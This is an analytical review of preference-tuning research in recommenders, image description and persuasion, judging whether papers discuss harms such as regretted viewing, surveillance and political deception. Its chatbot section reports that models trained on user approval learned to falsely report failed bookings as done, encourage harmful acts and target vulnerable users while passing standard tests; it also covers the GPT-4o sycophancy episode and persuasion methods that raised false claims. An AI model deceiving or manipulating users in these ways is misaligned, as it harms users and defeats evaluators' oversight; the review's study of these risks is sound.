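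One experiment by Zhu and colleagues is more useful than their impact statement. They extended the method to several levels of preference and tested it on film ratings, ranking five-star films above four-star films and so on. With their smallest model, the ranking score was about 12% higher than with a simple split into liked and not liked. A star rating is usually more considered than a click, since people tend to give it after watching the film. The site in the example could use the same extension to rank videos people regretted watching below ones they were glad to have watched. The extension improves accuracy, as Zhu and colleagues say, but it could also reduce the harm they don't mention.

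### Asking users whether they are satisfied

Li and colleagues come closest to addressing clicks that users regret. They argue that clicks and watch time are noisy and biased substitutes for satisfaction, so they ask viewers directly, "Are you satisfied with this video?" The question appears below the video once someone has watched seven seconds or half of it, and viewers can answer "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain".

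The app shows the question in about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those questions get a click, so there is less than one answer per 10,000 views. Most of the engineering is meant to keep these answers from being outweighed by the far more numerous clicks. A separate part of the network learns from the questionnaires and replaces the frozen reference model in a DPO loss, which transfers the questionnaire preferences to the main ranking. The main ranking still learns from behaviour too, so satisfaction is added to the old objective.

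Li and colleagues tested the system for seven days on 5.1% of the platform's main traffic, in two parts of the service. People reported more satisfaction and less dissatisfaction. They also spent 0.3% to 0.4% more time in the app and watched videos for about 0.5% longer. Li and colleagues interpret this as "sustained user value rather than short-term behavioral optimization".

That may be partly right. If the videos get better, people can reasonably choose to watch more of them, and the change is small, about 14 extra seconds for someone who uses the app for an hour a day. But seven days is too short to show sustained value, and overuse would also increase time in the app. The questionnaire can't distinguish between the two, because it asks about one video while that video is playing. The user in the example might well have tapped "satisfied" under the celebrity feud, and someone could be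 satisfied with each of 80 videos and still regret spending the evening on them.

The check on the questionnaire has a related weakness. Li and colleagues found that "satisfied" answers went with above-average engagement and "dissatisfied" answers with below-average engagement, and took this as evidence that the answers are valid. This standard check suggests that people weren't tapping at random, but the questionnaire is most valuable when answers conflict with behaviour, as when someone watches a video to the end and then calls it unsatisfying. Li and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

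The paper doesn't mention harm, so it stays at step 1, even though Li and colleagues did more about the gap between clicks and satisfaction than the other two teams. An improvement doesn't count on the five-step scale if authors describe it only as better performance. If Li and colleagues had named regret as a harm and presented the questionnaire as a remedy, the same work could have reached step 5. Still, they reported more time in the app as a success, which suggests that they weren't considering overuse. They could test for it by asking some users the next day whether their time had been well spent, and by reporting the results for the heaviest users separately.

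### Chatbots that learned to manipulate some of their users

The evidence on manipulation is stronger for chatbots. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that had already had safety training, to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. They used a relative of DPO called KTO, which learns from single outputs marked good or bad and so doesn't need pairs. In each round, the chatbot talked to users, other language models rated its messages, and the researchers trained it on the ratings. The conversations started from about 128,000 different situations in four settings:

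- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and liked messages that supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- When users asked it to book a trip, the booking tool failed, and users disliked hearing about the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.
- Some users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
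- On political questions, it learned to agree with even the most extreme views.

Most of these behaviours appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, learned them as well.

The most important result for recommenders comes from a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from hints in their background, such as signs that they were gullible or depended on it too much. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. It did no worse than the original model in standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Recommenders also adapt to each user, and their developers also tend to judge them by averages. An average over all users, like those Li and colleagues report, could rise even if the system treated 2% of them badly.

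Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training set, which hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often worked better, but in the booking setting the chatbot replaced its lies with subtler attempts to talk people out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

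The main limitation is that the users were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance that some would reward harm. The experiment therefore shows what training does with such feedback but doesn't measure how often real people give it. Williams and colleagues admit that the setting with harmful advice was unrealistic. They argue that the 2% result makes realism less important, since a few such users are enough. This argument is good for a product with millions of users, although a real chatbot would also have to find those users in much messier data.

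Tests on real users have found milder problems. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a chatbot to get more "Love" reactions and compared three versions in a live product, with at least a million prompts for each. The reactions increased, but the most heavily optimised version began ending conversations unnecessarily, which is the opposite of overuse. This shows that training on approval can lead a model to shortcuts outside a simulation, and that they are hard to predict.

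### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A more serious case occurred in late April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

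OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, the offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable results, and it chose to rely on the results.

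The ratings probably contributed to the problem, but we don't know how much. The same update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. The user tests more clearly failed. Users approved of a model that OpenAI withdrew within days, and OpenAI concluded that it had been wrong to release it. The seven-day test by Li and colleagues relied on similar evidence, namely that people stayed longer, pressed "like" more often and said they were satisfied.

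A recommender with the same problem would probably be harder to catch. Anyone can see that something is wrong with a flattering reply, but a slightly worse selection of videos looks normal, and each user sees a different selection. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests look good. A recommendation team could adopt the same rule, but it would first have to define bad behaviour for a recommender.

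### Haven't recommenders always optimised engagement?

People who build recommenders could reply that none of this is new. Recommenders have learned from clicks for decades. Bayesian personalised ranking, a method from 2009, uses the same logistic function as DPO to push a clicked item's score above an ignored one's, but without a reference model. Ding and colleagues point out that the two methods have similar foundations, and Li and colleagues use both in one system. If a recommender tuned with DPO keeps people up late, one trained with Bayesian personalised ranking could too.

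This is a good reason not to blame preference tuning for the whole problem, but it doesn't excuse authors from discussing what their own methods change. The same is true of other harms that a whole subfield shares.

One change is that recommendations become more accurate. On Ding and colleagues' book data, the best older recommender picked the right book 42% of the time, and the best language model without preference tuning did so 53% of the time. S-DPO raised this to 67%, and Ding and colleagues' own method raised it to 75%. If people click on some items they later regret, a model that predicts clicks better will also recommend more of those items. The difference may be small on a mature platform, though. When Li and colleagues ran a live test against a strong existing system, time spent and satisfaction changed by about 1% or less.

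Language models can also follow a user's history more closely. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) used language models to reorder real YouTube recommendations to match a user's watch history. For users who had already watched extremist or conspiratorial videos, two of the three models ranked more such videos near the top. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning, but the researchers concluded that these models magnify whichever signal they are told to follow, and preference tuning on clicks supplies a very strong one. The effect could also grow if the resulting clicks become new training data, a kind of feedback loop that *EchoTrace* (2026) proposes as a hypothesis.

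The biggest change may be that a recommender built on a language model can write a case for an item, while an ordinary recommender can only choose among existing items. Zhu and colleagues tested their method on conversations as well as on ratings. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) argues that a chatbot can create a loop in which the user's mood shapes the reply and the reply then affects the mood. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system that learns individual preferences could gradually shift them towards whatever is commercially or politically useful. These are arguments rather than measurements, but they fit the results of Williams and colleagues, who also point out an important difference from ordinary RLHF. In RLHF, the model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, so it can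 exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share, whereas a recommender has a great deal of information about the person whose click it is meant to get.

Preference tuning also makes it easier to train on something better than clicks. Li and colleagues got a measurable improvement using viewers' answers about fewer than one in 10,000 views. A method that works with so little data could probably also learn from answers to a question asked the next morning. In the example, one such answer would be enough to make the guitar lesson the preferred video. Recommendation teams used to have a fair excuse for relying on clicks, because no other data was plentiful enough to train on, but that excuse is now much weaker.

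## Do visual perception papers consider surveillance?

An image-reading model answers questions about pictures. It can tell a blind person what is on the table, and it could also let the owner of a thousand cameras search the footage by typing a sentence. Preference tuning makes these models more reliable, mainly by teaching them not to describe things that aren't in the picture.

Four recent papers on these methods don't mention surveillance or any other way a better model could do harm. Their omissions are easier to defend than those in the recommendation papers, because the four teams wanted to reduce mistakes rather than add a new ability, and because the best evidence linking vision research to surveillance is older than DPO.

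### Why models describe things that aren't there

Researchers call an invented detail a hallucination. Many come from the language side of the model, which has read so many descriptions of kitchens that it mentions a sink whether or not the picture shows one. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, split the odds that a model will claim to see something into two factors. For a person in a street scene, with $v$ for the image and $x$ for the text so far, the split is

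$$\frac{P(\text{person}\mid v,x)}{P(\text{no person}\mid v,x)} = \frac{P(v\mid \text{person},x)}{P(v\mid \text{no person},x)} \times \frac{P(\text{person}\mid x)}{P(\text{no person}\mid x)}$$

The first factor on the right is the evidence in the picture, and the second is the model's prediction from the text alone. Training can reduce hallucinations by changing either factor, and which one it changes matters a great deal for surveillance.

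Suppose a photograph shows an empty street at night, with a bicycle leaning against a parked van. From the text alone, the model expects a person at odds of 4 to 1. The picture counts 2 to 1 against, so the model still claims to see someone two times out of three. Now suppose that training either raises the weight of the picture to 20 to 1 or lowers the expectation to 1 to 2. If the picture counts equally strongly in favour when somebody really is there, the model reports a person this often:

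| Model | Nobody is there | Somebody is there |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67% | 89% |
| After training that improves its eyesight | 17% | 99% |
| After training that lowers its expectations | 20% | 50% |

A test that counts only the people a model reports who aren't there would give the two trained models nearly the same score. A security guard would want the model that detects more of the people who are there, since the other misses half of them.

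### Pairs of answers and pairs of images

The simplest way to use DPO here is to pair one image with two answers. For the street photograph, the preferred answer might be "A bicycle leans against a parked van" and the rejected one "A man stands beside a parked van". The loss is the same as for text, except that every probability also depends on the image. If the log-probability ratio $\rho$ is +2 for the preferred answer and −2 for the rejected one, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the margin is 0.4 and the loss is about 0.51.

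But the model could reach that margin without looking at the picture, just by learning that sentences about bicycles do well. Several teams therefore add a second comparison, which keeps the answer fixed and changes the image:

$$m_{\text{image}} = \beta\,\big[\rho(y_w \mid \text{intact image}) - \rho(y_w \mid \text{altered image})\big]$$

In the example, the trainer blacks out the bicycle. A model that ignores the picture gives the bicycle sentence a ratio of +2 for both the original and the altered image, so the margin is zero and the loss is 0.69. To lower the loss, the model has to make the sentence less likely when the bicycle is hidden. If the ratio for the altered image drops to −1, the margin rises to 0.3 and the loss falls to 0.55.

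Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) combine both comparisons in *PEA-DPO*. To create the altered image, they mask a random 9% of the picture, repeat this 30 times, and keep the version that a separate image-comparison model rates least like the original. This tends to hide something important rather than a patch of sky. Their final method drops DPO's reference model and logistic function, so it is related to DPO but is not DPO itself.

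In *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) point out a mathematical flaw in the image comparison. In the derivation of DPO, the rescaling constant $Z$ cancels because both outputs answer the same prompt. Two different images have different constants, which do not cancel, and earlier methods left them out. Their method, SymMPO, takes two similar photographs, writes a good answer for each, and uses each answer as the rejected answer for the other photograph. Each comparison then involves only one image, so the constants cancel.

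*Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the flawed comparison but uses three wrong images instead of one, with the same kind of loss that S-DPO uses for recommenders. It picks images that are wrong in different ways, because a model that has learned to reject only green apples may still accept a pear.

Yang and colleagues mask an object in an image, such as the sink in a kitchen, until a detection program can no longer find it. They keep the image if the model still mentions the object in at least five of ten descriptions, then train the model on pairs of sentences about that image, one accurate and one with an invented object. Because the images are chosen to fool that particular model, the pairs target the errors it is most prone to.

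### Results and statements about harm

All four teams tested their methods on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, an openly available image-reading model from 2023. The last column gives each paper's place on the five-step scale.

| Paper | Test | Hallucination rate before | After | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues (PEA-DPO) | Object HalBench | 53.6% | 4.3% | 1 |
| Yang and colleagues (HII-DPO) | Object HalBench | 52.7% | 4.0% | 1 |
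| Liu and colleagues (SymMPO) | MMHal-Bench | 56.2% | 42.7% | 1 |
| Li and colleagues (MISP-DPO) | MMHal-Bench | 51.0% | 32.3% | 1 |

Object HalBench counts how many of a model's detailed descriptions of 300 images mention an absent object. MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, and a language model judges the answers. SymMPO reduced the number of hallucinated answers on MMHal-Bench from 54 to 41, while ordinary DPO on the same images and prompts reduced it to 47. MISP-DPO reduced the number from 49 to 31, and ordinary DPO reduced it to 36. Ordinary DPO therefore accounted for much of the improvement on this test, and the new methods gave five or six fewer hallucinated answers than it did.

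Newer models make fewer mistakes to begin with. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a hallucination rate of 15.0% on Object HalBench before Yang and colleagues reduced it to 2.8%.

None of the papers gets past step 1. Feng and colleagues list extra computation, the lack of tests on newer models, and a tendency to mention fewer of the objects actually present. SymMPO's stated limitations are weak performance on fine detail and the need to write extra answers. The MISP-DPO paper's only caveat is that scores from GPT models may be biased or inconsistent. These limitations are all technical. The step ratings are based on the main text of the PEA-DPO paper and the preprints of the other three, so a conference checklist might add a sentence or two.

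Only Yang and colleagues include an impact statement, which lists benefits but no harms. They write that their method makes AI more reliable, which matters in medical diagnostics and autonomous navigation, where "operational safety" requires accuracy. They add that it promotes more objective reasoning and gives other researchers a tool for finding weaknesses.

This doesn't deserve step 5, because the scale concerns harm that the work itself could cause or enable. The method reduces false descriptions, and a false description of a medical scan can hurt a patient, but fixing an existing fault doesn't mean the team has considered what its improved model could be used for.

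### Is a model with fewer errors safer?

Accuracy is often beneficial. A blind person who asks whether the road is clear needs the right answer. Accuracy also protects some people under surveillance, because if a model falsely reports a man beside a van, police could pursue whoever is nearby.

It also makes surveillance cheaper. A shopping centre with 200 cameras and a model that described each view once a minute would produce 12,000 descriptions an hour. At the rates Yang and colleagues measured, the untuned model would include something imaginary in about 6,300 of them, and nobody would bother to read the output. The tuned model would do so in about 480. That's still eight a minute, and grainy footage would probably be harder to describe than the ordinary photographs in the test. But a guard could use a second check to discard many of the false reports, and the system would start to look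 worth buying. Shoppers who object to having their visits recorded and searched would still object if the records were accurate.

One of Yang and colleagues' examples supports the same point. Given a black-and-white picture of a tree trunk with an object masked out, the untuned model described a park bench and a person standing near the right edge. The tuned model described the trunk and the black background. Yang and colleagues correctly present this as a more faithful description. For a company that sells alarms, the same improvement would mean fewer false alerts about intruders.

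The talk of safety may have drawn attention away from such uses in this impact statement. Yang and colleagues ran no tests on medical scans or driving. They extrapolated from photographs of everyday scenes to hospitals and vehicles, and could have extrapolated to street cameras just as easily. When a paper describes its purpose as mitigating a fault and making models trustworthy, its section on social impact can seem complete even if no one has asked who else might want to use the result.

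This doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the other three papers discuss safety much less, although all three use the word "alignment", and they omit harm just as completely. Perhaps the researchers thought of the work as mathematics and benchmarks, or didn't have to fill in a form that covered anything else.

### From vision papers to surveillance patents

*Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, provides the best evidence that vision research reaches surveillance. The study, which Nature Asia (2025) summarises in a press release, covers more than 19,000 papers from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. Two of the researchers, Kalluri and Birhane, had earlier worked on the four-level scale for discussions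 of negative potential.

The researchers closely read a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents, and found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans. The sampling error is about six or seven percentage points, so it is safe to conclude that most papers and patents do this. The number of papers linked to surveillance patents was five times as high in the 2010s as in the 1990s, but CVPR also grew a great deal over that period, so the share of papers with such links must have risen by less.

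404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* gives more detail on the coding in a 2023 preprint of the study. In the sample, 68% of the documents concerned human bodies or body parts, and only 1% dealt exclusively with non-human subjects. For the remaining documents, the researchers used a list of words that indicate surveillance.

Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works, lists Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT as the institutions whose papers contributed most. Birhane says the study found surveillance to be pervasive and normal in vision research, whereas people generally assume that only a small part of the field is harmful.

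Whether that is right depends partly on what counts as surveillance. "Data about humans" is a very broad category that includes what a driverless car has to extract to avoid running people over. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, defines surveillance more narrowly in its study of vision papers, as algorithms, such as facial recognition, that could be used to watch individuals or groups. CSET notes that many uses of these algorithms are benign, such as tagging friends in photographs. The four hallucination papers might well count under the broad definition but probably wouldn't under CSET's.

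Patent citations also have weaknesses as evidence of use. Applicants and examiners cite papers to show what was already known, so a citation doesn't mean the inventor built on the paper. Lawyers tend to list as many applications as they can, so a patent for a photo album may mention security cameras. Many patents never become products. These weaknesses would all make the link between perception papers and surveillance look stronger than it is.

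Patent data can also understate the link between vision research and surveillance. A company can use a published method without patenting anything, and an intelligence agency has good reasons not to file patents. CSET notes a similar problem with publication counts, which leave out classified work and unpublished industry research. The study by Kalluri and colleagues is therefore good evidence that people who want to patent surveillance technology find mainstream vision research relevant, but much weaker evidence of how much surveillance any given paper has caused.

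### What it would take to apply this to preference tuning

Kalluri and colleagues couldn't have studied preference tuning, because their sample ends three years before the DPO paper. Their finding would apply to preference-tuning papers only if five things were true.

| What would have to be true | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Vision papers still led to surveillance patents after 2020 | Likely, given the earlier trend, but outside the study's period |
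| The pattern includes models that describe images in words | Plausible. The study's examples include detecting people in everyday activities and analysing homes, streets and offices |
| Preference-tuning papers deal with people and the places they use | Partly true of the four papers |
| Somebody uses a preference-tuned model to watch people | None of the four teams did |
| Preference tuning makes that use noticeably easier or better | None of the four teams tested surveillance footage |

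On the third condition, the overlap is larger than the titles suggest. Yang and colleagues built a test for their method from about 800 altered photographs, sorted into scenes that include streets, offices, kitchens and bathrooms. Their paper is about "object hallucination", but "person" is one of the 80 kinds of object, and their dictionary lists words such as "girl", "worker" and "brother" under it.

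Kalluri and colleagues found this use of "object" throughout the field and consider it a way of obscuring surveillance. I doubt that Yang and colleagues meant to obscure anything, because the categories came with a standard dataset. But a NeurIPS organiser searching submissions for "surveillance" could still easily have missed a paper that calls people objects.

SymMPO's training data contains a more striking example. One prompt is "How do these people know each other?", paired with a photograph of two men and a woman eating at a table. The preferred answer is that they are a family. The same answer is the rejected one for a similar photograph of a larger group. Working out from pictures who is related to whom would be very useful to anyone mapping a dissident's contacts. The preferred answer is also a strange one to reward in a paper on hallucination, since a shared meal doesn't show that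 people are related. The training could teach a model to make confident guesses about relationships.

This prompt is one of about 21,400 taken from existing public datasets, so it isn't evidence of what SymMPO was designed to do. But it shows that questions about people's private lives can get into the preference data without anyone choosing surveillance as a topic.

The argument is weakest on its last two conditions. Papers that use preference tuning to identify people, read aerial photographs or carry out military tasks would bear directly on the fourth, because surveillance would be hard to dismiss as a remote possibility in those cases. The fifth depends on whether someone conducting surveillance would have done about as well without the method, which is a test that any claim of capability diffusion has to pass.

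### Does a general gain in accuracy call for a discussion of surveillance?

There is a good case that a paper on general image reading doesn't need to discuss surveillance. Better image reading helps in medicine, education, factories and aids for disabled people, and surveillance is one of many uses. If every team that improves a general model had to discuss surveillance, most would paste in the same sentence about misuse, and readers would learn to skip it. NeurIPS accepts this reasoning for generic algorithms.

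The four papers' results strengthen the case. Much of the improvement seems to come from caution rather than better perception. After PEA-DPO training, the smaller LLaVA model mentioned 46.7% of the objects that were really in a set of test images, down from 51.0%. HII-DPO did not change the model's score for reading text in images, a skill needed to read number plates. When Yang and colleagues added their altered images to another team's training data as image pairs, hallucinations fell even further, to 1.5%, but they found that this kind of training makes a model less likely to give details, which someone doing surveillance would want.

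Somebody who only needs to know whether a person is in the frame also already has better tools. Yang and colleagues used GroundingDINO, a free program that finds named objects in pictures, to decide which sentences were accurate. The image-reading model therefore learned from a detector that any camera owner could have used directly.

These points show that the four papers probably add little to surveillance today, but they don't quite show that there was nothing about surveillance to discuss. A detector can find a person, but it can't answer an open question such as who has been handing out leaflets. Image-reading models can attempt to, but their false answers are one of the main reasons they are unsuitable for this. Any method that makes their answers more trustworthy brings that use closer, even if it doesn't improve their visual perception.

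The objection about distance also depends on what the paper claims. Yang and colleagues mention benefits for hospitals and vehicles without testing either, and it's hard to see why street cameras would be further away. Their method might also appeal to someone doing surveillance because it needs no human labels and no commercial model. Anyone with a detector, some photographs and an open image-reading model could apply it to people alone, by masking pedestrians out of street scenes until the model stopped reporting pedestrians who weren't there.

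The paper could have reached step 4 by adding two sentences, one noting that the method reduces false reports of people and objects, which would make automated descriptions of camera footage more usable, and another noting that somebody could train it on people specifically with no human labelling. These points would be informative because they aren't true of every vision paper. The whole subfield shares the problem, but that is no better an excuse here than it was in ethics review.

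MISP-DPO's silence on surveillance seems more reasonable. Li and colleagues offer a general way of choosing wrong images and claim no particular application, so discussing surveillance would have been mostly guesswork. SymMPO would be similar if not for the question about how people know each other. Besides discussing the harm, its authors could have searched their 21,400 prompts for questions about relationships and identity, removed them, and checked whether the model still hallucinated less.

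## Do persuasion papers consider deception and political influence?

A chatbot trained to change people's minds is much closer to a harmful use than a more accurate image-describing model is to surveillance. A health department could use the chatbot to persuade hesitant parents to vaccinate their children, and an anti-vaccine campaign could use the same chatbot to discourage them. Authors who omit this risk can't easily argue that the harm was remote. Bai and colleagues had already named persuasion as a worrying commercial objective in 2022.

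Some applied papers on persuasion discuss false claims, but they contain much less about political use or about pressuring people with true statements.

### How persuasion becomes a training target

In persuasion research, the audience often decides which of two outputs is preferred. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes how Meta did this with advertisements. Advertisers on Facebook often test several wordings of an ad while keeping the image, title and target audience the same. The researchers paired these wordings and marked the one with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that lead to a click) as preferred, so Facebook users took the place of paid annotators. They fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to the pairs and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat with ordinary RLHF,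 plus a penalty that stops the ads from growing too long.

Suppose a bookshop tests "Come and see our new arrivals" against "Last day of our half-price sale", although it isn't holding a sale. If the second wording gets more clicks, it becomes the preferred output, and the preference pair doesn't record that it was false. The reward model may then score urgency and discounts highly, and the tuned model may suggest them to a shop that has no deadline or discount. Meta's advertisers have to select each text before it runs, which should catch many accidental falsehoods but won't stop an advertiser who likes the false version.

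Other teams use different signals. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a collection of 1.57 million pairs of promotional tweets. Each pair contains two similar messages that the same author posted at about the same time, one of which got far more likes. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) rewards a fundraising chatbot for donations, among other things.

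Many researchers use language models as the audience because testing on people is slow and expensive. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) uses DPO to train three open-source models to choose among psychological strategies. In one experiment, each model played both persuader and listener, and flattery did worse than no strategy with all four models tested. Many people liked the flattering version of ChatGPT, so a model may be a poor stand-in for a human listener when testing flattery.

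### An experiment with 76,977 participants

The best evidence on real people comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and they wanted to know how persuasive chatbots could become and why. That makes it an unusual applied paper, but a typical applied team could use the same methods.

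In three experiments, British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, had a conversation of two to ten turns with a model that tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The total of 76,977 participants counts some people more than once, and 42,357 different people took part. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

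Talking worked better than reading. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% further than a 200-word message that the same model had written, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect was still there a month later. The researchers then compared ways of making the models more persuasive:

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | +1.6 |
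| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 |
| A reward model chooses the replies of open models | +2.3 |
| A reward model chooses the replies of commercial models | +0.6 |
| Fine-tuning open models on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | +0.4 |

Hackenburg and colleagues report that post-training, meaning any training after the initial phase, increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting increased it by up to 27%. The average gain from the reward model was smaller than the 51% maximum. For the open models, it added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3, or about 32%.

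The small effect of personal information is surprising, since much of the public worry about political AI concerns messages tailored to each voter. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* summarises an earlier experiment with 900 people, which found a large advantage for GPT-4 when it had personal information. The newer study is far bigger and tried three ways of personalising, none of which added more than a point.

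### Choosing replies instead of changing weights

The reward model in this study did not train the chatbot. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and a separate model scored them for how much they would change the person's mind. The participant saw only the winner:

$$y^* = \text{the reply among } y_1, \dots, y_k \text{ with the highest } r(x, y_i)$$

The researchers made the scoring model by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations. They did not change the chatbot's weights, so without the scorer it would be only as persuasive as before. DPO would instead change the weights, making the chatbot more likely to write persuasive replies without a scorer.

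This selection helps more when the candidates are more varied. If their scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 will be about 1.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of 20 about 1.9. When the candidates are nearly the same, the standard deviation is tiny and so is the gain. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect this is why the reward model helped commercial models less, since their replies may be more uniform.

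The only persuasion training that changed a chatbot's weights was supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 persuasive conversations, and it had no clear effect. The study therefore shows that a reward model can learn to recognise persuasive replies, but it doesn't test the effect of training a chatbot against that reward model. A team could easily try this by marking the highest-scoring candidate for each turn as preferred and the lowest as rejected, then running DPO on the pairs. Meta's advertising results suggest that training of this general kind can work, at least for getting clicks.

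### What small models still need

Llama-3.1-8B became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model, when the reward model chose its replies. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. They mention actors who want to promote radical ideologies or stir up unrest in a rival country. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* lists the finding about small models among the study's main results.

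The finding needs a qualification, because the small model relied on a large one throughout. Anyone who copied the method exactly would depend on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI can refuse. It did so when El and Zou (2025) tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on election messages for *Moloch's Bargain*, a study of models that compete for an audience. OpenAI doesn't always refuse, since Hackenburg and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4o on political conversations through the same service. An open model could presumably do the scoring as well, though the study didn't test one.

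*ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025) needed no such help during the conversation. It trained a model with only 3 billion parameters to consider the listener's likely objections and estimate how strongly the listener held them. The model outperformed GPT-4o by a relative 39.4%, and the researchers released their code. However, the listeners were language models, so nobody knows whether it would beat GPT-4o with people.

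Model size is becoming less of an obstacle to the spread of persuasive capability than data. The reward model used 56,283 conversations with paid participants, which at nine minutes each total about 8,400 hours. Hackenburg and colleagues published their code and aggregated results but withheld the raw conversations to protect participants' privacy. This also withholds the part of the project that a propagandist would find hardest to replace.

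A political campaign that already exchanges messages with voters could collect its own data. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites an NPR report on AI in political text messages and a company's case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. These sources suggest that campaigns are at least interested. When the *Science* paper came out, AISI saw little evidence that anyone was using conversational AI to persuade people maliciously at scale. It also doubted whether many people would choose to have long political discussions with a chatbot without being paid.

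### More facts, and more false ones

The researchers extracted 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of each one. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of claims. It rated about 81% of all the claims as more accurate than not.

The most persuasive conditions produced less accurate claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the open models, the reward model lowered the share by about two points. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. Such a chatbot would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. It would make 22.5 factual claims per conversation, of which 30% would be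 inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average condition.

The models seem to have persuaded people mainly through the number of claims they made. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. AISI suggests that a model that keeps adding claims may run out of reliable facts and use weaker ones.

The false claims don't seem to have helped persuasion. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations made the open models about five points more accurate. So a team might be able to filter out false claims without losing much persuasiveness, as long as enough true ones remained. But it would have to measure accuracy first, since tracking only changes of opinion wouldn't reveal the problem.

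### Models that compete for customers and voters

El and Zou looked for the same trade-off in training that does change a model's weights. They had two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people with different backgrounds, each of whom chose between two versions of each text. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the version the majority preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought of each version. Neither method is DPO, because neither pushes the model away from the losing version.

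The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation. In each of these pairs, the two numbers come from different training runs. The sales gain and the increase in deception come from different training methods, while the vote gain comes from Llama and the increase in disinformation from Qwen. The third pair, 7.5% more engagement on social media with 188.6% more disinformation, describes a single model.

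The table below matches the figures correctly by using the second training method throughout. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained model, minus 50 percentage points. GPT-4o labeled whether each message was false or misleading.

| Task and model | Gain | False or misleading before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
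| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

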